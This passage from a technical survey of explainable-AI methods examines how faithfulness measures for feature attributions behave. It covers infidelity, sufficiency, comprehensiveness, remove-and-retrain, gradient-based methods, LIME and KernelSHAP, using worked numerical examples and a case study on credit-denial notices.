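No attribution can match all three rows, because the first two require both scores to be zero and the third requires them to add up to 1. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) points out the same contradiction in a related test. If the three removals are equally likely, the best attribution is (1/3, 1/3), which still has an infidelity of 1/9. An explainer that gives one number per feature cannot avoid this error, because those numbers cannot describe how the sensors interact.

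Joint removal alone is also a weak test, because any two scores that add up to 1 pass it, including (1, 0) and (5, −4).

Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the best attribution depends on the choice of changes. It approaches the gradient when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time. It equals the fall in the model's output from removing each feature when the changes set one feature at a time to zero. It equals the Shapley values that SHAP estimates when the changes remove groups of features with a particular set of probabilities. A low infidelity may therefore mean only that the test uses the same changes as the explainer. A no-free-lunch theorem shows that no explainer is best for every neighbourhood.

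The changes should therefore suit the question. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels takes away little information when their neighbours remain.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many explanations only name features, without giving them scores that could predict a change. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, propose two measures for this case. The first extends top-K sufficiency to any set R of named features. With f as the probability of the class that the model originally predicted,

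sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the named features alone are enough to support the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depends on those features.

A list of features can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If an explanation of the alarm names only x₁, its sufficiency is 0, the best possible value, because one sensor is enough to sound the alarm. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value here, because the other sensor still sounds the alarm without x₁. For a safe that opens only with two keys, f(x) = x₁x₂, naming one key gives an ideal comprehensiveness of 1 but the worst possible sufficiency, also 1. Naming both sensors or both keys gives ideal scores on both measures.

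The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also report the result for a random ranking of words. On movie reviews, the average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for simple gradients and 0.058 for random rankings. LIME scored higher than simple gradients on six of the benchmark's seven datasets. This comparison probably favours LIME, because LIME chooses words by deleting words and observing the output, which is similar to how the test works.

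The sufficiency score also depends on which values replace the features outside R. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes three options: fixed baseline values, random values drawn from the data conditional on the features in R, and the most damaging values within a small distance of the input. These options differ in strictness. For example, an applicant's income might be enough for loan approval if the other features are average, but not if each of them could be slightly worse than it is.

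### How the number of named features affects the scores

An explanation that includes every feature has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and, for most models, a very high comprehensiveness. It is therefore only fair to compare explanations of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues set the length to the average amount of text that human annotators marked as evidence in each dataset. They also average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that the result does not depend on a single cut-off.

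List length can determine which feature list scores best. For f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + 2x₃ at (1, 1, 1), x₃ is the best single feature to keep but is not in the best pair. Comprehensiveness also ranks a different list first at each length.

| Features named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 3 |
| x₃ | 3 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 3 |
| x₁, x₃ | 3 | 5 |

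Removing x₁ disables the product, so x₁ scores higher on comprehensiveness than x₃ as the single feature. Adding x₃ to x₁ then raises the score more than adding x₂, because the product is already disabled.

Averaging over lengths creates a different problem by favouring models that rely on few features. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features, whose contributions are (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) and (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2). They remove features in order of their true contributions and average the fall in output over all four steps. The average comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, even though both attributions are exactly right. The second model scores higher only because more of its output depends on one feature. A developer who trains a model for sparsity could therefore raise this score without making its explanations more accurate.

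Edin and colleagues rescale each faithfulness score relative to the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could achieve, because these limits differ between models. On short restaurant reviews, the highest achievable value was about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be good for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of explainers for the same model. Raw scores therefore seem acceptable for comparing explainers on one model, though Edin and colleagues tested only text classifiers. Rescaling also requires a long search to find the limits.

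Shortening an attribution also affects its infidelity, by an amount that depends on the changes tested. In the earlier example of 100 features that contribute 0.01 each, setting all but ten scores to zero removes 90% of the total score. If the test removes one feature at a time, the infidelity is only 0.00009 despite this loss, because each missing score is tiny. If the test removes all 100 together, the infidelity is 0.81, because the attribution predicts a fall of 0.1 instead of 1.

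### Three choices behind every test

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega describe measures of this kind by three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how the evaluator combines the results into one number.

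Infidelity compares the input with randomly changed versions of it, assesses each by the squared gap between the predicted and actual fall in output, and aggregates the results by averaging. Comprehensiveness removes all the named features at once for a single comparison and counts a large fall in output as favourable. Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation removes random, fixed-size groups of features and correlates the groups' total scores with the resulting falls in output, so multiplying every score by ten makes no difference. Shanklin and colleagues express eight existing measures in terms of comparisons, assessment and aggregation.

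Any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The infidelity test removes one feature at a time, and the other two measures use the two features with the highest scores.

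| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on one measure. The one with a perfect infidelity score is the worst on the other two measures, because its scores match the effects of removing single features, while those measures test removing pairs. The model is fairly ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output. But Shanklin and colleagues constructed it to produce these reversals, so the proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often.

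They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of features could mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The evaluator has to justify the choice of meaning by the explanation's purpose, because more precise measurement cannot settle which is right.

The case study concerns the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which state the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of related features, and the notice lists the groups with the largest shares.

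Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because these notices are meant to tell applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published example uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

The way Shapley values treat interactions is harder to justify. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named items. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

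The standard measures give opposite rankings for this notice. Removing missed payments and inquiries lowers the risk score by 5.5, while removing missed payments and high credit use lowers it by 7, so the notice would do better on comprehensiveness if it listed credit use instead of inquiries. The original notice does better on sufficiency, because missed payments and inquiries account for 5.5 points on their own, while missed payments and high credit use account for only 3. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would not solve the problem in general. If a penalty applied when either of two items was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

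### Inputs the model has never seen

Almost all these measures run the model on inputs with missing parts, such as a photograph with most of its pixels replaced by grey. These inputs may look nothing like the model's training data. If the prediction changes sharply, the removed pixels may have been important, or the model may handle such images badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy an image classifier can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They trained a classifier to 76.68% accuracy, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, and accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still present, and the first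 classifier failed mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

The remove-and-retrain test removes the pixels that an explainer ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than a random one. The three basic gradient-based explainers tested did no better than random rankings.

However, retraining means that the test evaluates new networks instead of the model being explained. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, a retrained network may rely on the other and lose no accuracy when the first is removed, which makes a correct attribution look wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing features in several stages, so that accuracy drops visibly once no remaining feature carries that information.

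Hooker and colleagues' test on artificial data illustrates the difference. Only four of the 16 features carry information about the outcome, and a deliberately bad ranking places the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly as these twelve are removed, which the researchers treat as a false success for the ranking. With retraining, accuracy holds until the informative features are removed. But all 16 features share a source of noise, and the best linear model gives weight to the twelve uninformative ones because they help to cancel it. The original model used them, so the test without retraining was at least partly right about that model. Retraining measures what information the data contain rather than local faithfulness.

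The method requires many rounds of training, and it scores large sets of explanations together, so it cannot show whether one applicant's explanation is faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the method persistently favours blurry attributions.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to part of the original argument. They point out that when a single trained model's confidence falls after its input features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall. But the model did not learn during training how to respond to such inputs, so its response may depend on the random starting values of its parameters. Suppose a model classifies single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. Every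 importance score then depends on the model's arbitrary response to that symbol, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

One proposal is to add a masked copy of each example to the training data, with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words left in place. Across six text datasets, this made models much more robust to missing words and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Evaluators can then test individual explanations of the deployed model without retraining it for each test. But this only helps if the developer plans for it, because training an existing model on masked examples produces a different model.

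Some language models learn to handle missing words during ordinary training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which learns by filling in randomly masked words. It therefore learns to treat the mask symbol as a sign that no information is available at that position, so an evaluator can remove words by masking them without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

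Simple models avoid much of the problem without special training. A linear model applies the same weights to every input, realistic or not, so removing a feature changes the output by exactly that feature's contribution relative to the chosen reference value.

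## Gradient-based attribution

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient as an explanation of a single prediction. If a model returns the probability p(x) of the positive class, the score of feature i is the partial derivative

φᵢ = ∂p(x) / ∂xᵢ

A positive score means a small increase in the feature raises the probability, and the size of the score is the rate of that change. For models with more than two classes, Baehrens and colleagues differentiate the probability of not belonging to the predicted class, which reverses the signs.

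Their largest test used a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations in DNA from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained it on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for another 4,512. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures tend to make compounds mutagenic, and nine of these had mostly positive gradients. The gradients also showed a local exception. Substructures called epoxides make many compounds mutagenic, but not steroids. Among compounds containing an epoxide, the epoxide gradient was just below zero for almost all steroids and positive for almost all other compounds. A single epoxide score for the whole model would have hidden this difference. But the blame problem applies here, because nobody knew independently what the model had learned.

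### Logistic regression

For a logistic regression, anyone can check the gradient against the weights. The model computes a weighted sum z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and converts it to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), and z rises by wᵢ for each unit of xᵢ, so

∂p / ∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) wᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so the gradient has the same direction as the weight vector, with the same signs, ranking and proportions. Its length depends on how confident the model is.

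| Predicted probability p | Gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25w |
| 0.9 | 0.09w |
| 0.99 | about 0.01w |
| 0.999 | about 0.001w |

The shrinkage doesn't affect the Gini index or the entropy, which depend only on relative sizes. But the number of scores above a fixed threshold falls as p approaches 1, so confident predictions seem to depend on fewer features.

It also makes scores from different predictions hard to compare. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) computes gradients for several logistic regressions. For one banknote, the feature with the largest weight, −10.24, had a gradient of −0.54. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, body mass index had a weight of 2.86 but a gradient of the same size, 0.54, because the diabetes model was less confident. Differentiating the log odds z instead of p removes the factor and gives w for every input.

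The gradient of a linear model gives its weights, not each feature's contribution to the prediction, so it is exactly as sparse as the model. A spam filter with 50,000 weighted words gets 50,000 non-zero scores, even for an email with twelve words. These scores are correct, since adding any of the absent words would change the prediction, but they are a poor summary of why the filter flagged the email.

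### Dense gradients in neural networks

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = b₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where hidden unit j is on if wⱼ·x + bⱼ > 0 and off otherwise. The gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the units that are on. A feature scores exactly zero only if its weight is zero in all of these units or its terms cancel. Ordinary training rarely produces either, so the gradient is usually dense.

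Gradient attributions for image classifiers also look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) consider two explanations. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the derivatives may fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. To test the second explanation, they gradually changed an image into a slightly altered copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially.

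Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training makes Integrated Gradients sparser, and it has a similar effect on the plain gradient. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, compared networks trained against attacks of different strengths on two image datasets. Networks trained against stronger attacks had a larger share of gradient components below a given threshold. This is partly because adversarial training shrinks the whole gradient, which pushes more components below any fixed threshold. But the Hoyer index, a measure of sparsity that ignores overall scale, also rose.

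Adversarial training raised the Hoyer index when the attacks could shift every pixel by up to ε, but not when they were limited by Euclidean distance. To explain this, Lunk and colleagues prove that a close variant of adversarial training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average sum of absolute gradient components plus a measure of the classifier's complexity. The result holds as the data and the number of hidden units grow and ε shrinks, and the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer.

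Even a sparser gradient has few exact zeros, so a short explanation still requires a cut-off. Which features pass the cut-off depends on their units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its gradient by 1,000, although the model's predictions and the contribution of income stay the same. Baehrens and colleagues standardised the features in their tabular tests, so one unit of each feature is one standard deviation.

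### Where the gradient is zero

A feature can be essential to a prediction and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same happens with two features in the fire alarm example, where the gradient is (0, 0) when both sensors are triggered.

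The gradient is also zero at the top of a peak. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two. The probability of the middle cluster's class is highest at that cluster's centre, so the gradient there is zero even though moving left or right would change the class. They suggest using the second derivatives to find the direction in which the output curves most, which identifies the relevant feature. This direction has no sign, because moving either way has the same effect. The method doesn't work in a flat region, where the second derivatives are also zero.

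A decision tree returns the same value for every input that reaches the same leaf, so its gradient is zero except at the split thresholds, where it is undefined. Using this gradient as an attribution gives every feature a score of zero, which is accurate for tiny changes to the input but useless to a reader.

One way around this is to use larger steps. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (Wycoff, 2024) estimates a gradient from the tree's splits. Suppose a split on floor area divides properties ranging from 40 to 120 m², with an average price of $200,000 on the smaller side and $280,000 on the larger. The estimate is twice the difference in price divided by the width of the range, or $2,000 per square metre. The difference is doubled because the centres of two equal halves are half the range apart. The algorithm follows the input from the root to its leaf and updates one feature's estimate at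 each split. A feature that doesn't appear on this path scores zero, so a path with four splits gives at most four non-zero scores.

This makes the attribution sparse, but it changes what the scores describe. Adding one square metre usually leaves the tree's prediction unchanged rather than raising it by $2,000. Wycoff proves that the estimates converge to the gradient of the smooth function that the tree approximates, which doesn't describe how the tree itself behaves near the input. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) similarly replaces derivatives with differences between predictions at points far enough apart to cross split thresholds. Averaging over many trees also makes a forest's output smoother than a single tree's.

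### The Parzen-window stand-in

Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed a more general method for models without useful gradients. It imitates the model with a smooth classifier and differentiates that instead:

1. Run the model on a set of points and record the label it gives each one. The true labels play no part, and the user can generate as many points as needed.
2. Estimate how densely the points of each label are packed around any location x. Each point xᵢ adds k(x − xᵢ), where k is a bell-shaped Gaussian kernel of width σ. The estimated probability of label c is the total for points labelled c divided by the total for all points.
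3. Choose the σ for which the imitation's labels disagree least often with the model's on a separate set of points.
4. Differentiate the estimated probability at the input.

The result of the last step simplifies to a form much like that of logistic regression. If q is the estimated probability of the predicted class, its gradient is

∇q = q(1 − q) (m₁ − m₂) / σ²

Here m₁ is the average position of the points with the predicted label, weighted by their closeness to the input, and m₂ is the same weighted average for all other points. The explanation is the direction from one average to the other.

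This formula produces dense scores. Two averages almost never agree exactly in any feature, so even a feature that the model ignores gets a nonzero score. If a tree approves loans on income alone and income rises with age, the approved neighbours will tend to be older and age will get a sizeable score. The method also uses only the model's labels, so, as Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge, two models that agree on every label get identical explanations even if they use different features. Ribeiro and colleagues later used this method as a baseline in their gold-set tests.

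The kernel width σ determines how local the explanation is. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine that returns only labels, on two-dimensional data with a curved class boundary. With the narrow width that best matched the model's labels, the vectors were informative near the boundary but zero inside each class. Inside a class, the kernel gives almost no weight to points of the other class, so q is nearly 1 and the factor q(1 − q) is nearly 0.

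With a moderately larger width, vectors inside the classes also pointed towards the other class. When the width was too large, only two directions remained in the whole plot, one for each predicted class, and some vectors pointed the wrong way. This follows from the formula, because a very wide kernel weights all points almost equally, so m₁ and m₂ become the overall class averages and every input in a class gets the same direction.

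Baehrens and colleagues therefore recommend the moderately larger width in this example, which agrees less with the model but gives a more useful explanation because it avoids zero vectors. Close agreement on labels is also weak evidence that the scores are right. On images of handwritten digits, the imitation disagreed with the original classifier on only 2% of test examples, but many classifiers with different gradients could match the labels equally well.

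### Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

Three common variants start from the plain gradient of the model's output f. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each feature's contribution relative to zero. In any model, features with a value of zero score zero, which makes the attribution sparser. Whether this helps depends on whether zero means that a feature is absent. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black pixels have the value 0, the explanation of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

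The derivative is still evaluated only at the input, so the score is zero wherever the function is flat. Multiplying the derivative by xᵢ also assumes that the slope is constant between xᵢ and zero. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the score is 3 × 6 = 18, although the output is only 9.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

φ = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

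Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found little visible improvement from using more than 50 noisy copies. Baehrens and colleagues had suggested a similar average over a small box around the input to reduce the effect of outliers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes SmoothGrad as slightly less local than the plain gradient, which is as local as possible. The size of this difference depends on the noise level σ.

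SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which cancels fluctuations that change sign from copy to copy and makes the maps look cleaner. Averaging doesn't set scores to zero, and it can give more features non-zero scores if the noise moves some copies into a region where the model uses those features. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answers to compare them with, so their results are better evidence of visual clarity than of faithfulness. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proposes making SmoothGrad sparse by adding a penalty on the number of non-zero scores, which means solving an optimisation problem instead of taking an average.

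Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline u to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − uᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(u + α(x − u)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input solves the problem of the flat region. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(u), a property called completeness. Computing them takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. A feature equal to its baseline scores zero, so the choice of baseline affects sparsity.

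This sacrifices locality, because most of the line may be far from the input. For example, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂ + 0.5) equals 2 at the input (2, 1). The second term is only 1.5, so neither small changes in x₂ nor setting it to zero affects the output. The table uses (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
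| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.5 |

On the first half of the line from the baseline to the input, x₂ + 0.5 is the larger term, so Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a third of the total score. This reasonably describes how the output rises from 0.5 to 2 along that line, but it misdescribes the model near the input, where x₂ has no effect.

None of the three variants helps with decision trees. The derivative is zero at almost every noisy copy and almost every point on the line, so the averages are zero too. Completeness also fails because it requires a continuous model, and a tree's output jumps at its thresholds.

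### The uniqueness argument

Potyka and colleagues argue that the plain gradient is the only locally faithful attribution for differentiable classifiers with continuous features. Their property, local quantitative faithfulness, requires that for any change h in the input

f(x + h) = f(x) + Σᵢ hᵢφᵢ + e(h)

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than h itself, so that e(h) / ‖h‖ approaches zero as h does.

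The gradient φ satisfies this condition by the definition of a derivative. Suppose another attribution s satisfies it too. If only feature i changes, by an amount h, the two predictions of the new output differ by h(φᵢ − sᵢ), which equals the difference between their errors. Dividing by h shows that φᵢ − sᵢ equals a quantity that approaches zero as h does. Since φᵢ and sᵢ don't depend on h, they must be equal.

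The proof is correct, but the property is essentially the textbook definition of the gradient. Whether this property is the right definition of local faithfulness matters more, and depends on several assumptions.

Requiring the model to be differentiable excludes decision trees. This is less of a problem for networks like the one above, which are non-differentiable only where a hidden unit switches on or off. Requiring continuous features excludes text, since a review cannot contain 1% of a word. Potyka and colleagues attribute the noisy gradients seen in text and images to such discrete data. For images, the experiment by Smilkov and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because the derivatives fluctuated along a continuous line. Potyka and colleagues argue more convincingly that a faithful explanation of an erratic model should also be erratic.

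The property also doesn't guarantee accuracy for a change of any particular size. Take f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the gradient is 2. For a step of 0.1, a score of 2 predicts an output of 1.2, while a score of 2.1 predicts the correct output, 1.21. The gradient is more accurate only for steps smaller than 0.05. It may therefore be a poor guide for a loan applicant who wants to know the effect of one fewer missed payment, which is a step of fixed size.

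Han and colleagues found the same dependence with a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the alteration was random noise. When the features were set to zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and several perturbation-based explainers did better.

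Finally, the property assumes that scores are rates of change, so contributions fail it even when they are correct. This weakens Potyka and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP doesn't capture the behaviour of logistic regressions. They base it on finding little correlation between SHAP's scores and the models' weights, but SHAP estimates contributions rather than weights.

Potyka and colleagues also define a weaker property that concerns only signs. If a feature has a positive score, a small increase in it must raise the output and a small decrease must lower it. The reverse must hold for a negative score. Any attribution that satisfies this property has the same signs as the gradient wherever both are non-zero. But an attribution of all zeros also satisfies it, because the condition applies only to non-zero scores. A stricter version requires features with a score of zero to have no local effect,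 but then some inputs have no valid attribution. For example, if a model's probability rises with x², it increases in both directions from x = 0, so no score for x is valid there, whether positive, negative or zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues start from different requirements and reach a different conclusion. One requirement is that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement in regions where the model's output is flat, because the gradient there is zero. They cite a theorem showing that only methods that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input satisfy completeness and three other conditions. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally.

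Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to this result. If a method may average over several paths, Shapley values meet the same conditions and can give different scores from Integrated Gradients. For f(x) = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole score to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

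## Perturbation-based attribution

Perturbation-based methods also work where gradients are uninformative or undefined, as with decision trees or when the features are whole words. They differ from one another mainly in which features they remove together and how they turn the resulting model outputs into scores.

### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, scores each feature by how far the output falls without it:

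φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

For a linear model, this is exactly the feature's contribution. An input with M features takes M + 1 model calls, including one for the unaltered input.

The method misses features that back each other up. Suppose the fire alarm with two smoke sensors also gets a heat sensor, and returns a danger score instead of just sounding:

f(x) = 0.9 × min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1x₃

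If all three sensors are triggered, the output is 1. Silencing either smoke sensor alone does not change the output, so the leave-one-out scores are (0, 0, 0.1). Only the heat sensor gets a nonzero score, although smoke accounts for 90% of the output.

Greedy removal deletes the feature whose absence lowers the output most, retests the remaining features, and repeats. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version, it stops when the predicted class changes or when it has removed K features. Although it removes features jointly, it chooses them one at a time. In the alarm example, it removes the heat sensor first, and then neither smoke sensor stands out because silencing only one has no effect. With K = 2, the list contains the heat sensor and an arbitrary smoke sensor. Ribeiro and colleagues found that greedy removal did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regressions because, they explain,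 changing a single feature often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged.

### LIME step by step

LIME removes random groups of features and fits a linear surrogate to the results:

1. Divide the input into M parts that a reader can recognise, each either on or off. For text, the parts are the different words. For images, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and switching one off turns it grey. The model itself may use something less readable, such as numerical word embeddings.
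2. Generate N altered copies of the input. For each copy, draw at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using the kernel π(z) with width σ. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with at most K non-zero weights to the outputs. Its weights are the attribution.

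The procedure is an approximate solution to one optimisation problem:

minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) over all surrogates g

L is the surrogate's weighted squared error and Ω is its complexity. For a decision tree, Ω could be the tree's depth. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and to infinity otherwise. Minimizing the sum therefore selects the most faithful surrogate within that limit, rather than trading faithfulness against sparsity.

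Finding that surrogate exactly is impractical because a review with 200 different words has about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ possible sets of ten. LIME instead uses a shortcut that Ribeiro and colleagues call K-LASSO. It lowers the lasso's penalty until K features have non-zero weights, then discards those weights and refits the K features by ordinary least squares. The refit undoes the lasso's shrinkage, but the lasso may not have selected the best K features.

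In this procedure, K sets the sparsity. The kernel width σ, the sampling method and the replacement for missing parts define the neighbourhood, and so what "locally faithful" means. The choice of parts affects both criteria. Superpixels make explanations of images much shorter, but no set of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the whole image is sepia. A linear surrogate may also be unfaithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the samples and showing it to the user.

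If LIME weights all eight on/off combinations of the alarm's inputs equally, the surrogate is 0.225 + 0.45x₁ + 0.45x₂ + 0.1x₃, and with K = 2 LIME correctly selects the two smoke sensors. Each scores 0.45 because it changes the output by 0.9 in the half of the copies where the other smoke sensor is off, and leave-one-out never tests those copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues show how useful such an explanation can be, using a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects.

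### KernelSHAP

In the alarm example, LIME's surrogate predicts 1.225 for an input whose actual output is 1. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* argues that LIME's kernel and penalty are chosen heuristically, and that the resulting scores may violate three reasonable requirements. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model's output at the input. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. The third requirement is that missing features score zero. Only Shapley values meet all three. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from adding it, over all possible orders of adding the features.

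KernelSHAP obtains these values from the same kind of regression as LIME. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the kernel with

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where s is the number of parts that are on and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts from M. The weight is infinite when all parts are on or all are off, which forces the surrogate to match the model in both cases. For the alarm, the scores are again (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), but the constant is zero, so they add up to the output of 1.

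For an input with ten parts, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy with nine parts on, 0.0014 to a copy with five on, and 0.1 again to a copy with only one on. LIME's weights keep falling as more parts are turned off. KernelSHAP is therefore less local than LIME, because it weights an almost empty input as heavily as an almost complete one. It also lacks LIME's built-in sparsity, so a short explanation requires a separate cut-off.

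The exact regression uses every combination of parts, which is feasible only for small M. In practice, KernelSHAP samples combinations, as LIME does.

| Explainer | Model calls | With M = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | M + 1 | 51 |
| Greedy removal of K = 10 features | about K × M | 456 |
| LIME | N, chosen by the user | often 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP, exact | 2ᴹ | about 10¹⁵ |
| KernelSHAP, sampled | N, chosen by the user | hundreds or thousands |

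The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the model. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes.

### A test with planted rules

In a test from November 2026, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compares these explainers on language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers in a single pass instead of writing text. The models read routine medical notes and were told to rate a note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The code words have no medical meaning, so when a model obeys the rule, they are the gold set.

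The table shows the share of code words among the top-ranked words, where the number of top-ranked words equals the number of code words. It includes only cases in which the model followed the rule. Each row has 22 to 28 evaluations from four models.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
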